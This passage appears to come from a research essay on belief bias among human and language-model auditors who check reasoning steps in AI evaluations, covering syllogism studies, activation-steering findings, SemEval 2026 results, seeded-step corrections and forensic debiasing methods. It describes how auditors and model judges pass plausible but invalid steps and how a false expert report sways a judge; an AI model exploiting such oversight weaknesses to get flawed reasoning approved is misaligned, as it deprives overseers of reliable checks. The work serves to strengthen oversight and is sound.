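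Such a study would not need to be very large to detect a change in the criterion. If auditors have a d′ of about 1, roughly 120 judgments would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.7, about the size that Dube and colleagues found with syllogisms. A loss of discriminability is much harder to detect. The analysis of 993 people could not rule out a difference in d′ of up to about 0.3, and detecting a difference that size would take about 2,700 judgments, nearly as many as Ought collected. Both estimates assume that the judgments are independent, so a real study would need more judgments to allow for differences between auditors and between steps.

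## Language models as judges of validity

Collecting judgments from language models is faster and cheaper than collecting them from specialists. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, obtained 26,880 verdicts on syllogisms for about $500. If models were also free of belief bias, they could take over the auditor's job. But Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, who provided the first evidence in 2022, reported that language models, like people, judge arguments partly by their content and tend to accept those with true conclusions. Researchers call this tendency a content effect.

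### Fourteen models on the same syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises reversed, and one with both changes. Fourteen models judged all 160 arguments, and 12 of them did worse on conflict items than on the others. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points across all 14 models. It was below 2 points for the four most accurate models, which each judged at least 99 per cent of the arguments correctly, and reached 46.9 points for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

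Much of the average gap probably has nothing to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues' totals imply that 64 of the 82 non-conflict items were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflict items were. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78 per cent on the non-conflict items and 26 per cent on the conflict items, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16 per cent of the valid arguments.

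It is possible to estimate the gap each model would have shown if believability had made no difference to it:

Expected gap = 0.52 × (accuracy on invalid arguments − accuracy on valid arguments)

The factor 0.52 is the difference in the share of invalid arguments (64/82 − 20/78). The table shows the formula's results for six of the models.

| Model | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid accepted (%) | Reported gap (points) | Expected gap without belief (points) |
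|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 9 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | 0 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 9 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 2 | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 54 | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Over all 14 models, the expected gap averages about 7 points, which leaves only about 4 points attributable to belief. Gemma 3 27B seemed to do better on conflict items, but belief probably did affect it, because a model that accepts over half of all invalid arguments should have had an even larger advantage on those items. The 4-point figure may be an underestimate, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions, such as statements about blargs, as unbelievable, even though people have no belief that contradicts them. These made up 80 of the 122 conclusions in that category.

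These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, for direct verdicts on a different set of English syllogisms, and it judged about 98 per cent of them correctly. The typical participant in the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues combined would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. A good model therefore judges plain syllogisms much better than most people do.

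### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the content effect inside ten models. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces each word. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and find which direction the points move when the model's answer changes.

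The models did two tasks. In one, they judged whether syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, were valid. Some had true conclusions ("some dogs are canines") and others had false ones ("some dogs are cats"). In the other, they saw only the conclusions and judged whether these were true. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at every layer just before the answer. For each model, they averaged the activations for the arguments it labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". The same subtraction on the other task gave a direction from "false" to "true". They sorted the items by the model's own answers, even when these were wrong, to find what the model treated as valid.

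To test whether the directions affected the model's answers, they added the validity direction to the activations when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every verdict when done in the late layers, but almost none in the early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two models they examined most closely, it averaged between about 0.5 and 0.64. The yes-or-no format or the shared vocabulary could have produced this similarity, so they computed directions for two other yes-or-no tasks, one about harmful requests and one about whether one category includes another. These directions' cosine similarity to the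 validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

Adding or subtracting the *plausibility* direction while a model judged *validity* also reversed many of its verdicts, though in a smaller set of late layers, and the validity direction reversed judgments of truth. In the drug example, steering the model towards "true" could change a correct rejection of "D is in group X" to a pass, with no change to the child answers. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity between the two directions went with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the content effect.

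The next table shows how often the two models accepted each kind of argument, first when they answered immediately and then when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Valid, plausible (%) | Valid, implausible (%) | Invalid, plausible (%) | Invalid, implausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, at once | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, at once | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
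| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

Belief affected the students' judgments in 1983 most on invalid arguments. It affected these models most on valid arguments, and their typical mistake was to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was false, as with the step about thalidomide. For Qwen3-14B answering immediately, the signal detection formulas give a c of −0.3 for plausible conclusions and 0.8 for implausible ones. This shift is about the same size as in the second 1983 experiment, although the model was far better than the students at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

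Written reasoning removed most of the effect but did not significantly change the similarity between the two directions, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that has written out the steps can base its verdict on them, and the overlap matters only when the model has little other basis for a verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not settle this question. They suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, so models rarely see a valid argument for a false conclusion.

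They also tried to correct the bias. They subtracted the average activations on the truth task from those on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from about 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. Correcting a human auditor's threshold would similarly reduce the bias without preventing many mistakes.

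### The SemEval competition

In early 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, invited teams to build systems that judge whether an argument is valid regardless of its content. One training example was the argument that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The correct answer was "invalid", even though the conclusion is true. Harder versions of the task added irrelevant premises or used 11 other languages.

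The English test had 191 arguments in four groups of about 48: valid and believable (VB), valid and unbelievable (VU), invalid and believable (IB), and invalid and unbelievable (IU). If these letters stand for the percentage of correct answers in each group, the content effect was:

CE = ¼ × (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

The first two terms compare believable with unbelievable arguments. The last two compare valid with invalid ones, so they also reflect a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". A system that called every argument invalid would have a content effect of 50, even though content did not affect its answers.

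The organisers ranked systems by a score that combined this measure with accuracy:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in the task, which had an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21. Its score was its accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + 3.21), or 95.29/2.44, which is about 39. A perfect system scored 100.

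A single wrong answer can lower the score sharply. On the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, a team with one wrong answer out of 191 scored 57.68. Another team got four wrong but scored 95.81, because its mistakes were spread evenly over the groups. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with 98 per cent accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance alone on a test of this size. They found that only four of the submissions differed significantly from an unbiased system. Below the perfect scores, the ranking therefore gives little information about which systems were biased.

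At least nine teams had perfect scores on the English test. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, and Muhamad and colleagues used much the same method. A language model rewrote each argument in a standard form, such as "All A are B", and an ordinary program looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The program therefore judged each argument without access to its subject matter. The model would rewrite the step to "D is in group X" as "All A are B, all C are B, so all C are A", and the program would reject it whatever the letters stood for.

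Translating an argument into logical formulas does not by itself remove belief bias. Kartáč and colleagues used a small model to turn each sentence into a formula and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, to decide whether the conclusion followed. On their validation data, this method had an accuracy of 96 per cent and a content effect of 2.3. When the small model judged the formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79 per cent and the content effect rose to 20, somewhat worse than when it judged the original sentences. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so their content could still mislead the model.

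Training on arguments with placeholders instead of real names can also help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way, and it scored 44.86. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes other small models that learned from a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation, but they scored only 27.80 without a solver.

The weak point of these systems is the translation into logical formulas, because a program given the wrong formula checks a different argument from the original. In French, "dog" and "canine" can both become "chien", which turns the premise that all dogs are canines into "all dogs are dogs". Muhamad and colleagues' system rejected a valid argument for this reason when it worked from the French text. In the example they use to explain their method, the original argument concludes that all cats are animals, but the standard form they give for it wrongly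 concludes that all cats are felines.

Test writers can also be wrong about whether a conclusion follows. Muhamad and colleagues give an example in which they say plausibility misled Gemini 3 Flash: no bikes are cars, and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The model judged the argument valid, but it was labelled invalid in the answer key. The conclusion follows from the second premise if any bikes exist, and the organisers had told teams to assume that categories have members. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds, which the organisers apparently marked invalid because it broke the rules for how a syllogism arranges its terms. Kartáč and colleagues also attribute ten of the 21 errors their system made on its validation data to incorrect labels.

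### A judge that supplies the missing rule

A syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, but a step in a real tree may leave something out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on such steps in *LogicGraph*. They generated problems in formal logic, turned them into short stories, and had models prove a conclusion one step at a time, citing the facts and rules used in each. The cited statements correspond to child answers.

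Under Rule 5 of one problem, if something was operational and dispensers were present, then something was under control. One model had already proved "operational" and took "dispensers" from the list of facts. It then concluded "controlled" from these two statements alone, without citing Rule 5.

The step is invalid because "operational" and "dispensers" could be true while "controlled" is false, and neither cited statement excludes that case. Rule 5 would exclude it, and a second model's proof, which cited Rule 5, was valid. Prover9 accepted the step that cited Rule 5 and rejected the one that omitted it. The language models that Wu and colleagues used as judges accepted both, apparently because they supplied Rule 5 themselves.

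A judge should fail the incomplete step even though Rule 5 was available elsewhere in the problem, because in a tree this kind of omission leaves a statement unchecked. Suppose the only child answer is "D is in group X" and the node's answer is "D lengthens the QT interval". A judge that has learned from medical texts that drugs in group X lengthen the interval may pass the step. But the general claim about group X is not a child answer, so no auditor further down will examine it. If D is the one drug in the group that doesn't lengthen the interval, each auditor can approve their part of the tree and the answer will still be false. The judges in Ought's experiment made a similar mistake when they overlooked missing evidence about the films.

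Filling a gap differs somewhat from belief bias, because the judge adds a premise and may then reason correctly. But the two probably occur together. A judge that knows a rule leading to an answer will usually find that answer plausible, whereas no familiar rule would lead to an implausible answer such as that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy. Judges that fill gaps should therefore wrongly pass mainly plausible answers. Wu and colleagues did not vary plausibility, so their data cannot confirm this.

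Model judges also rejected valid steps. In one case, the premises were that either R or M is true, that R rules out infection, and that M rules out infection. It follows that there is no infection, but a model judge rejected the step, perhaps because it combined several inferences into one.

Overall, the model judges agreed with the annotators on 77 to 87 per cent of steps. When a model only translated each step and Prover9 decided whether it followed, agreement was 98 to 99 per cent. The annotators were four of the paper's co-authors, and the stories had begun as formulas, which makes them unusually easy to turn back into formulas. An inference from two clinical trials to a claim about drug D does not begin as a formula. Prover9 would reject it, however good the trials were, because the conclusion is only probable.

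### Longer and looser steps

The results on syllogisms do not carry over directly to such steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 99 per cent of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms correctly, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the annotators on only 86 per cent of the steps in Wu and colleagues' proofs. Being able to construct a valid proof evidently does not guarantee noticing flaws in someone else's, since Gemini 3 Pro was also the best model at constructing proofs, with at least one valid proof for 96 per cent of the problems.

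In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini judged reasoning steps that the researchers had deliberately altered. It tended to write that a step "does not follow" or contradicted something earlier when it caught the alteration, and that the step "directly follows" when it missed it. Misses were more common in steps full of procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute", and catches were more common in steps with fractions or equations to check. *C2-Faith* interprets the misses as the model accepting steps because they seemed plausible. The wording alone is weak evidence for that, since a model, like the students of 1983, may produce reasons that fit a verdict it reached in some other way. The difference between kinds of steps is more informative, and it suggests that model judges may be least reliable when an argument is mostly prose.

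*DERELAB* (2026) found a related bias in reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, as when someone expects a bird to fly and then learns that it is a penguin. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, models too often kept an earlier conclusion when new evidence went against it. Extended reasoning reduced the bias in one of the models, as it did with syllogisms. An auditor who takes the child answers as given does not have to revise earlier conclusions, so the result bears only indirectly on judging a single step.

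A more direct concern is that a model may answer the wrong question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked models to confirm what a speaker believed. If a speaker has just said they believe the earth is flat, a model asked whether the speaker believes this should answer yes. Yet the most common strategy in the models' written reasoning was to check whether the belief was true. A model auditor could make the same mistake and judge whether a conclusion is true when the organisers had asked whether it follows.

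Models can also trust a source too much. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges had to decide whether another system had moved a database correctly. One had received a false report from a supposed expert that something was wrong. Both judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one with the false report still failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

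### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Even a biased model would be useful alongside a human auditor if they made mistakes on different steps. Suppose a step passes only if both accept it. The invented auditor described earlier passed 69 per cent of invalid steps with believable answers, and Qwen2.5-32B, answering immediately, accepted 33 per cent of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would pass about 22 per cent of such steps. If the human also passed every bad step that the model passed, the figure would be 33 per cent, so the human would add no protection.

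Language models may make different mistakes from people. Qwen3-14B rejected 39 per cent of valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it answered at once, close to the 38 per cent that students rejected in the second 1983 experiment. But it accepted only 9 per cent of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, while the students accepted 66 per cent. A model like this could catch many of the plausible but invalid steps that people accept, though it might also reject valid arguments for surprising conclusions, as people do.

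Models and specialists are more likely to make the same mistakes on steps with missing premises. Models learn much of what they know from the same textbooks and papers as specialists, so a pharmacologist and a model may both supply the same unstated rule about group X and be wrong about the same exception. You can't tell this from their separate accuracy figures, because two judges who each pass 10 per cent of bad steps might pass the same ones or entirely different ones. The only way to find out is to have both judge the same steps.

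## Audit procedures that could measure or reduce the bias

The acceptance rates from the second 1983 experiment give a rough idea of how much belief bias could harm an audit. Specialists judging steps in their own field might have quite different rates, so the figures below are only illustrative.

Suppose auditors who accept steps at the same rates as the students judge 1,000 steps, of which 100 are flawed, and flag every step they reject. Of the 900 good steps, 800 have plausible answers. The table compares two audits. In the first, 50 of the flawed steps have plausible answers. In the second, 90 do, as might happen after developers trained the system on auditors' verdicts.

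| Steps | Chance of a flag (%) | First audit: steps | First audit: flags | Second audit: steps | Second audit: flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, plausible answer | 34 | 50 | 17.0 | 90 | 30.6 |
| Flawed, implausible answer | 87 | 50 | 43.5 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Good, plausible answer | 14 | 800 | 112.0 | 800 | 112.0 |
| Good, implausible answer | 38 | 100 | 38.0 | 100 | 38.0 |
| All steps | | 1,000 | 210.5 | 1,000 | 189.3 |

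The auditors catch about 60 of the 100 flawed steps in the first audit and about 39 in the second. They also flag fewer steps overall in the second, so anyone who counted only flags would think the system's reasoning had improved, although just as many steps were flawed.

### Correcting the count with seeded steps

To estimate the true number of flawed steps, the organisers can seed the audit with steps whose correct verdict they already know, without telling the auditors which these are. They need seeds of all four kinds. For plausible and implausible answers separately, the seeds supply a catch rate, *h*, which is the proportion of flawed seeds that auditors flag, and a false-alarm rate, *f*, which is the proportion of good seeds that they flag. (Both rates count rejections, whereas H and F in the signal detection formulas counted acceptances.) If π is the proportion of real steps in a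 group that are flawed, then:

flagged = πh + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the correction:

flaw rate = (flagged − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge whether answers are correct.

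In the second audit, the auditors flagged 16.0 per cent of the 890 steps with plausible answers. The formula gives a flaw rate of (0.160 − 0.14)/(0.34 − 0.14), or about 10 per cent. They flagged 42.5 per cent of the 110 steps with implausible answers, which gives (0.425 − 0.38)/(0.87 − 0.38), or about 9 per cent. Apart from rounding, these rates match the true counts of 90 and 10 flawed steps.

The calculation fails if the organisers ignore whether the answers are plausible. With equal numbers of the four kinds of seed, the pooled *h* would be 60.5 per cent and the pooled *f* 26 per cent. The auditors flagged 18.9 per cent of all steps, so the estimated flaw rate would be minus 21 per cent. The pooled *f* is too high because half of the good seeds have implausible answers, compared with one in nine of the good real steps. The organisers must therefore sort the real steps by plausibility as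 well. They could ask specialists who are not auditing those steps to rate the answers without seeing the arguments, much as 32 people rated the conclusions for the 1983 experiments.

### Why weak auditors give noisy estimates

Because the formula divides by *h* − *f*, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result when the two rates are close together. For plausible answers in the example, *h* − *f* is only 0.20. If the estimate of *f* from the seeds were 12 per cent instead of 14, the estimated flaw rate would rise from 10 to 18 per cent. If it were 16 per cent, the estimated flaw rate would fall almost to zero.

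Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the auditors flag a proportion *p* of *n* real steps, and the organisers use *g* good seeds and *b* flawed ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/g + π² h(1 − h)/b] / (h − f)²

With 100 good and 100 flawed seeds, the 95 per cent interval around the 10 per cent estimate is about 33 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from zero to 43 per cent. Most of this uncertainty comes from the good seeds, because most real steps are good. Using 175 good seeds and 25 flawed ones narrows the interval to about 28 points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first and using its results to decide how many of each kind to add. Even if the organisers knew *h* and *f* exactly, the interval with 890 steps would be about 12 points either way.

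A better judge makes the correction far more useful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of comments that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had recognised 87 per cent of the similar pairs and wrongly classified 3 per cent of the others as similar, so *h* − *f* was 0.84. The correction also needs enough items with known answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

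The organisers could instead have careful reviewers determine the correct verdict for a random sample of real steps. If the reviewers judged 200 of the plausible steps correctly, the interval would be only about 4 points either way. But reviewers may share the auditors' bias, whereas the correct verdict on a seed is known from how its writer built it.

Reusing old seeds to audit a new system could also mislead organisers, because seeds written in one system's style may be a poor guide to how auditors treat another's steps. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem with an AI judge that marked two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's *h* − *f* was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. In one comparison that used a single set of rates for both models, the corrected result confidently favoured the less accurate model.

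### What seeded steps cannot represent

The correction assumes that auditors treat a real step in the same way as a seed with a similarly plausible answer. But errors inserted on purpose may differ from those a system makes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the bugs that contractors inserted into AI-written code were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than natural bugs that people had already found. Seeds copied from errors found in past audits, by contrast, are probably easier to spot than average because someone has already caught them, so *h* would come out too high. Neither method can supply flaws that no specialist has learned to recognise.

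Auditors may also notice which steps are seeds. Many airports test their security staff by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34 per cent had a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. A step about an invented group of drugs could stand out in the same way among steps about real ones.

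Forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes, so the Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases among its real casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center did this for fingerprints, firearms, drugs and several other kinds of evidence.

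Even well-disguised seeds can change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that was present in only 10 per cent of displays. Adding displays with known targets, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the other Ts. When a later experiment used two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays had contained it. Seeds that all contained an undistributed middle might likewise make auditors better at noticing that fault but no better at noticing missing evidence. The measured *h* would then be too high for many real flaws.

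This side effect could still be useful, since catching more flaws also helps an audit. Feedback on the seeds might help too. Crane reports that Ball (2013) found that feedback reduced belief bias, but Ball did not use signal detection theory, so it is unclear whether people reasoned better or only changed their threshold. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues found that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

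### Stating what follows before seeing the answer

The correction estimates how many steps are flawed but not which ones, so the 61 flawed steps that passed in the second audit would still be in use. To catch more of them, the organisers could try to reduce the influence of the answer's plausibility on auditors. Research in psychology and forensic science suggests several ways to do this, but nobody appears to have tested the four described below on steps from AI evaluations. Researchers have come closer with translation into logic, which they tested on steps from proofs that models wrote. Forced choice would need a second version of every step, and written reasons did not remove the bias from people's ratings. Seeding an audit with all four kinds of step is also only a proposal, although researchers have used the correction formula with AI judges and inserted errors into AI-written code.

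Showing auditors only the child answers at first might reduce the bias. They would write down what follows from those answers, then see the node's answer and compare the two. An auditor who had written "nothing follows about D's group" would find it harder to pass "D is in group X" just because it sounded right.

Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, expected people to show less bias when they produced a conclusion than when they judged one. They gave 186 university students eight problems each. Some students judged conclusions and others wrote their own. In half of each group's questionnaires, the logical answer to every problem conflicted with belief. One problem stated that all things with a motor need oil and that automobiles need oil. It does not follow that automobiles have motors. The other questionnaires replaced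 "automobiles" with a made-up word, "opprobines". The table shows error percentages calculated from the average scores.

| Argument | Judging, made-up word | Judging, familiar word | Producing, made-up word | Producing, familiar word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A are B; C is B; so C is A (invalid) | 43 | 62 | 40 | 74 |
| All A are B; C is not A; so C is not B (invalid) | 29 | 47 | 29 | 49 |
| All A are B; C is A; so C is B (valid) | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
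| All A are B; C is not B; so C is not A (valid) | 35 | 31 | 34 | 50 |
| All problems | 29 | 38 | 30 | 49 |

Familiar words increased errors by about 30 per cent when students judged conclusions and by 63 per cent when they produced them. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that producing a conclusion protects people from belief bias. The premises about automobiles were apparently enough to bring the believable conclusion to mind. When the valid conclusion was unbelievable, students tended to give no firm conclusion, so an auditor might write that nothing follows about thalidomide.

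*Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Morley, Evans and Handley, 2004) found the opposite. Belief influenced people in two experiments where they judged conclusions, but not in two where they produced their own. The evidence is therefore mixed. Neither study tested the second half of the procedure, in which the auditor sees the answer and compares it with what they wrote, and a plausible answer could still influence the auditor then.

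Writing a conclusion also takes longer than judging one, and many conclusions may follow from the same child answers. The organisers could limit the task by asking what the child answers establish about one question, such as whether D is in group X, and offering the options "yes", "no" and "they leave it open". An easier precaution is to avoid showing the answer first. Lambell and colleagues found that people reasoned worse in one condition where they saw the conclusion before the premises, although this order did not increase the influence of belief.

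### Replacing telling words

If the organisers replaced "thalidomide" with "drug T", the auditor would have no reason to disbelieve that drug T is safe in pregnancy. The auditor could then judge the inference without having to set aside what they know about thalidomide.

The 1989 experiment replaced only one term of the argument with a made-up word and left the rest in ordinary language. Among students who judged conclusions, those who saw a made-up word made fewer errors on both invalid forms but about as many on the valid ones. The error rate with made-up words was still nearly 30 per cent, so neutral wording can remove the influence of belief without making people good at logic.

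Neutral wording can also keep specialists from using what they know. A pharmacologist who reads "all A are B, C is B, so C is A" may not think of the antibiotic that would expose the error in the QT example. Hiding only the name of drug D would be better, because the auditor would still know that the argument is about drugs and the QT interval. When the steps of an argument are not strictly deductive, even this could remove something important. Whether two trials support a conclusion may depend on the drug's dose or how long it stays in the body, and those details might have to be hidden too because they could reveal which drug it is.

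Someone also has to reword the argument, and a mistake would leave the auditor judging a different one, as happened when systems translated syllogisms into logic. To check for this, the organisers could have a second person restore the original words and compare the result with the original step.

### Evidence before context

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's. They are supposed to judge only the prints, but they may know that the suspect has confessed or that another examiner has already declared a match. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other examiners confirmed the match.

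Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this famous error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair actually came from a case in which that expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all the pairs matched.

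The five were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again declared a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Five experts are a very small sample, and no comparison group re-examined their old cases without the misleading story. According to Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), examiners reach a different conclusion about 10 per cent of the time when they see the same evidence again. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five experts would change their conclusions is less than one in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation. But the story was unusually strong. It gave any expert who believed it good reason to think that the prints did not match, even though the experts had been told to ignore it.

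Milder context seems to have a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners changed 17 per cent of their previous judgments after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Examiners without such information changed 10 per cent, which is not much lower, though the two figures come from different prints and examiners. The evidence for some effect is broad. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

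The proposed remedy is to control the order in which examiners receive information. *Sequential Unmasking* proposed this for DNA evidence in 2008, and *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) proposed a version called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing anything about the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who forms an opinion of the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. Irrelevant information, such as a confession, stays hidden. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error.

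Critics reply that context can make decisions more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed is more likely to have left the print. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Thompson's answer, a model of the whole process from forensic examination to verdict. If irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. The same argument applies to a tree of steps, where whoever combines the verdicts may already have taken the answer's plausibility into account.

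Most of this research shows that context can mislead examiners, but this does not prove that sequential unmasking prevents mistakes. The method also takes work to introduce. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* offers laboratories a tool for applying an expanded version of it, and notes that they had little concrete guidance before.

In an audit, the auditor would see the child answers before the node's answer. The organisers could withhold the rest of the tree, the other auditors' verdicts and the track record of the AI system that wrote the step. This should reduce the kind of trust that Recchia and colleagues observed when people knew that the AI was usually right. But the auditor must eventually see the node's answer, whereas a forensic laboratory can hide a confession permanently. The organisers also cannot hide what a pharmacologist already knows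 about drug D. Sequential unmasking is therefore likely to work better against outside influences than against the auditor's own beliefs.

### Auditors who confer

Several auditors could also discuss each step, since one may notice what the others miss. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) tested group discussion with Argentinian undergraduates. In the first study, 119 students judged eight syllogisms alone, and 120 did so in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

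| Argument | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 84 | 95 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 53 | 69 |
| Invalid, believable | 61 | 50 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 88 | 91 |

Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers out of eight, compared with 5.70 for individuals, but the improvement came from valid arguments. Groups did not do significantly better on invalid arguments as a whole, and they did significantly worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. An individual's "yes" to a believable conclusion raised the odds that the argument was valid by a factor of about 2.2, and a group's "yes" raised them by a factor of about 1.9.

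The statistical tests counted each student separately, although members of a group had to give the same answer. The 120 students formed at most 40 groups, so the tests overstate the evidence for both the gains and the loss.

In the second study, 115 students judged the syllogisms alone, then in groups, then alone again. The groups again did better on valid arguments but not on invalid ones. When the students went back to working alone, they kept some of the improvement on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. They saw the same eight problems all three times, so practice may have helped.

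Group discussion works much better on some other problems. Massolo and colleagues cite a 1998 study of the Wason selection task, a test of deductive reasoning, in which about 9 per cent of people succeeded alone and 70 per cent in groups. They suggest that when a conclusion is believable, all the members of a group may look for a situation that supports it, and a group is more likely than one person to find one.

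The organisers could therefore ask one member to look only for a counterexample, such as the antibiotic in the QT example. They should also collect each person's verdict before the discussion. The Mayfield case shows that extra reviewers can give little protection when they already know the first reviewer's conclusion. Discussion also takes up auditors' time, since four auditors who discuss one step could have judged four steps separately.

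### Using seeds to test a shield

The organisers could test any of these procedures by giving some auditors the shielded version of a seeded step and others the ordinary version. They would need to compare all four kinds of seed. If a shield raised the catch rate for flawed steps with plausible answers from 34 to 50 per cent, but also raised false alarms on good ones from 14 to 26 per cent, it would mainly have made the auditors stricter. The simple signal detection formula gives a d′ of about 0.65 in both cases. A procedure that improved their reasoning would raise the catch rate without a matching rise in false alarms.

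To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 34 to 50 per cent, the organisers would need about 150 judgments of flawed steps with plausible answers under each procedure, and more if each auditor made many of them. This comparison would be a much smaller task than estimating the flaw rate precisely with weak auditors, and it would provide the first direct evidence on whether these safeguards work for steps from an AI evaluation.
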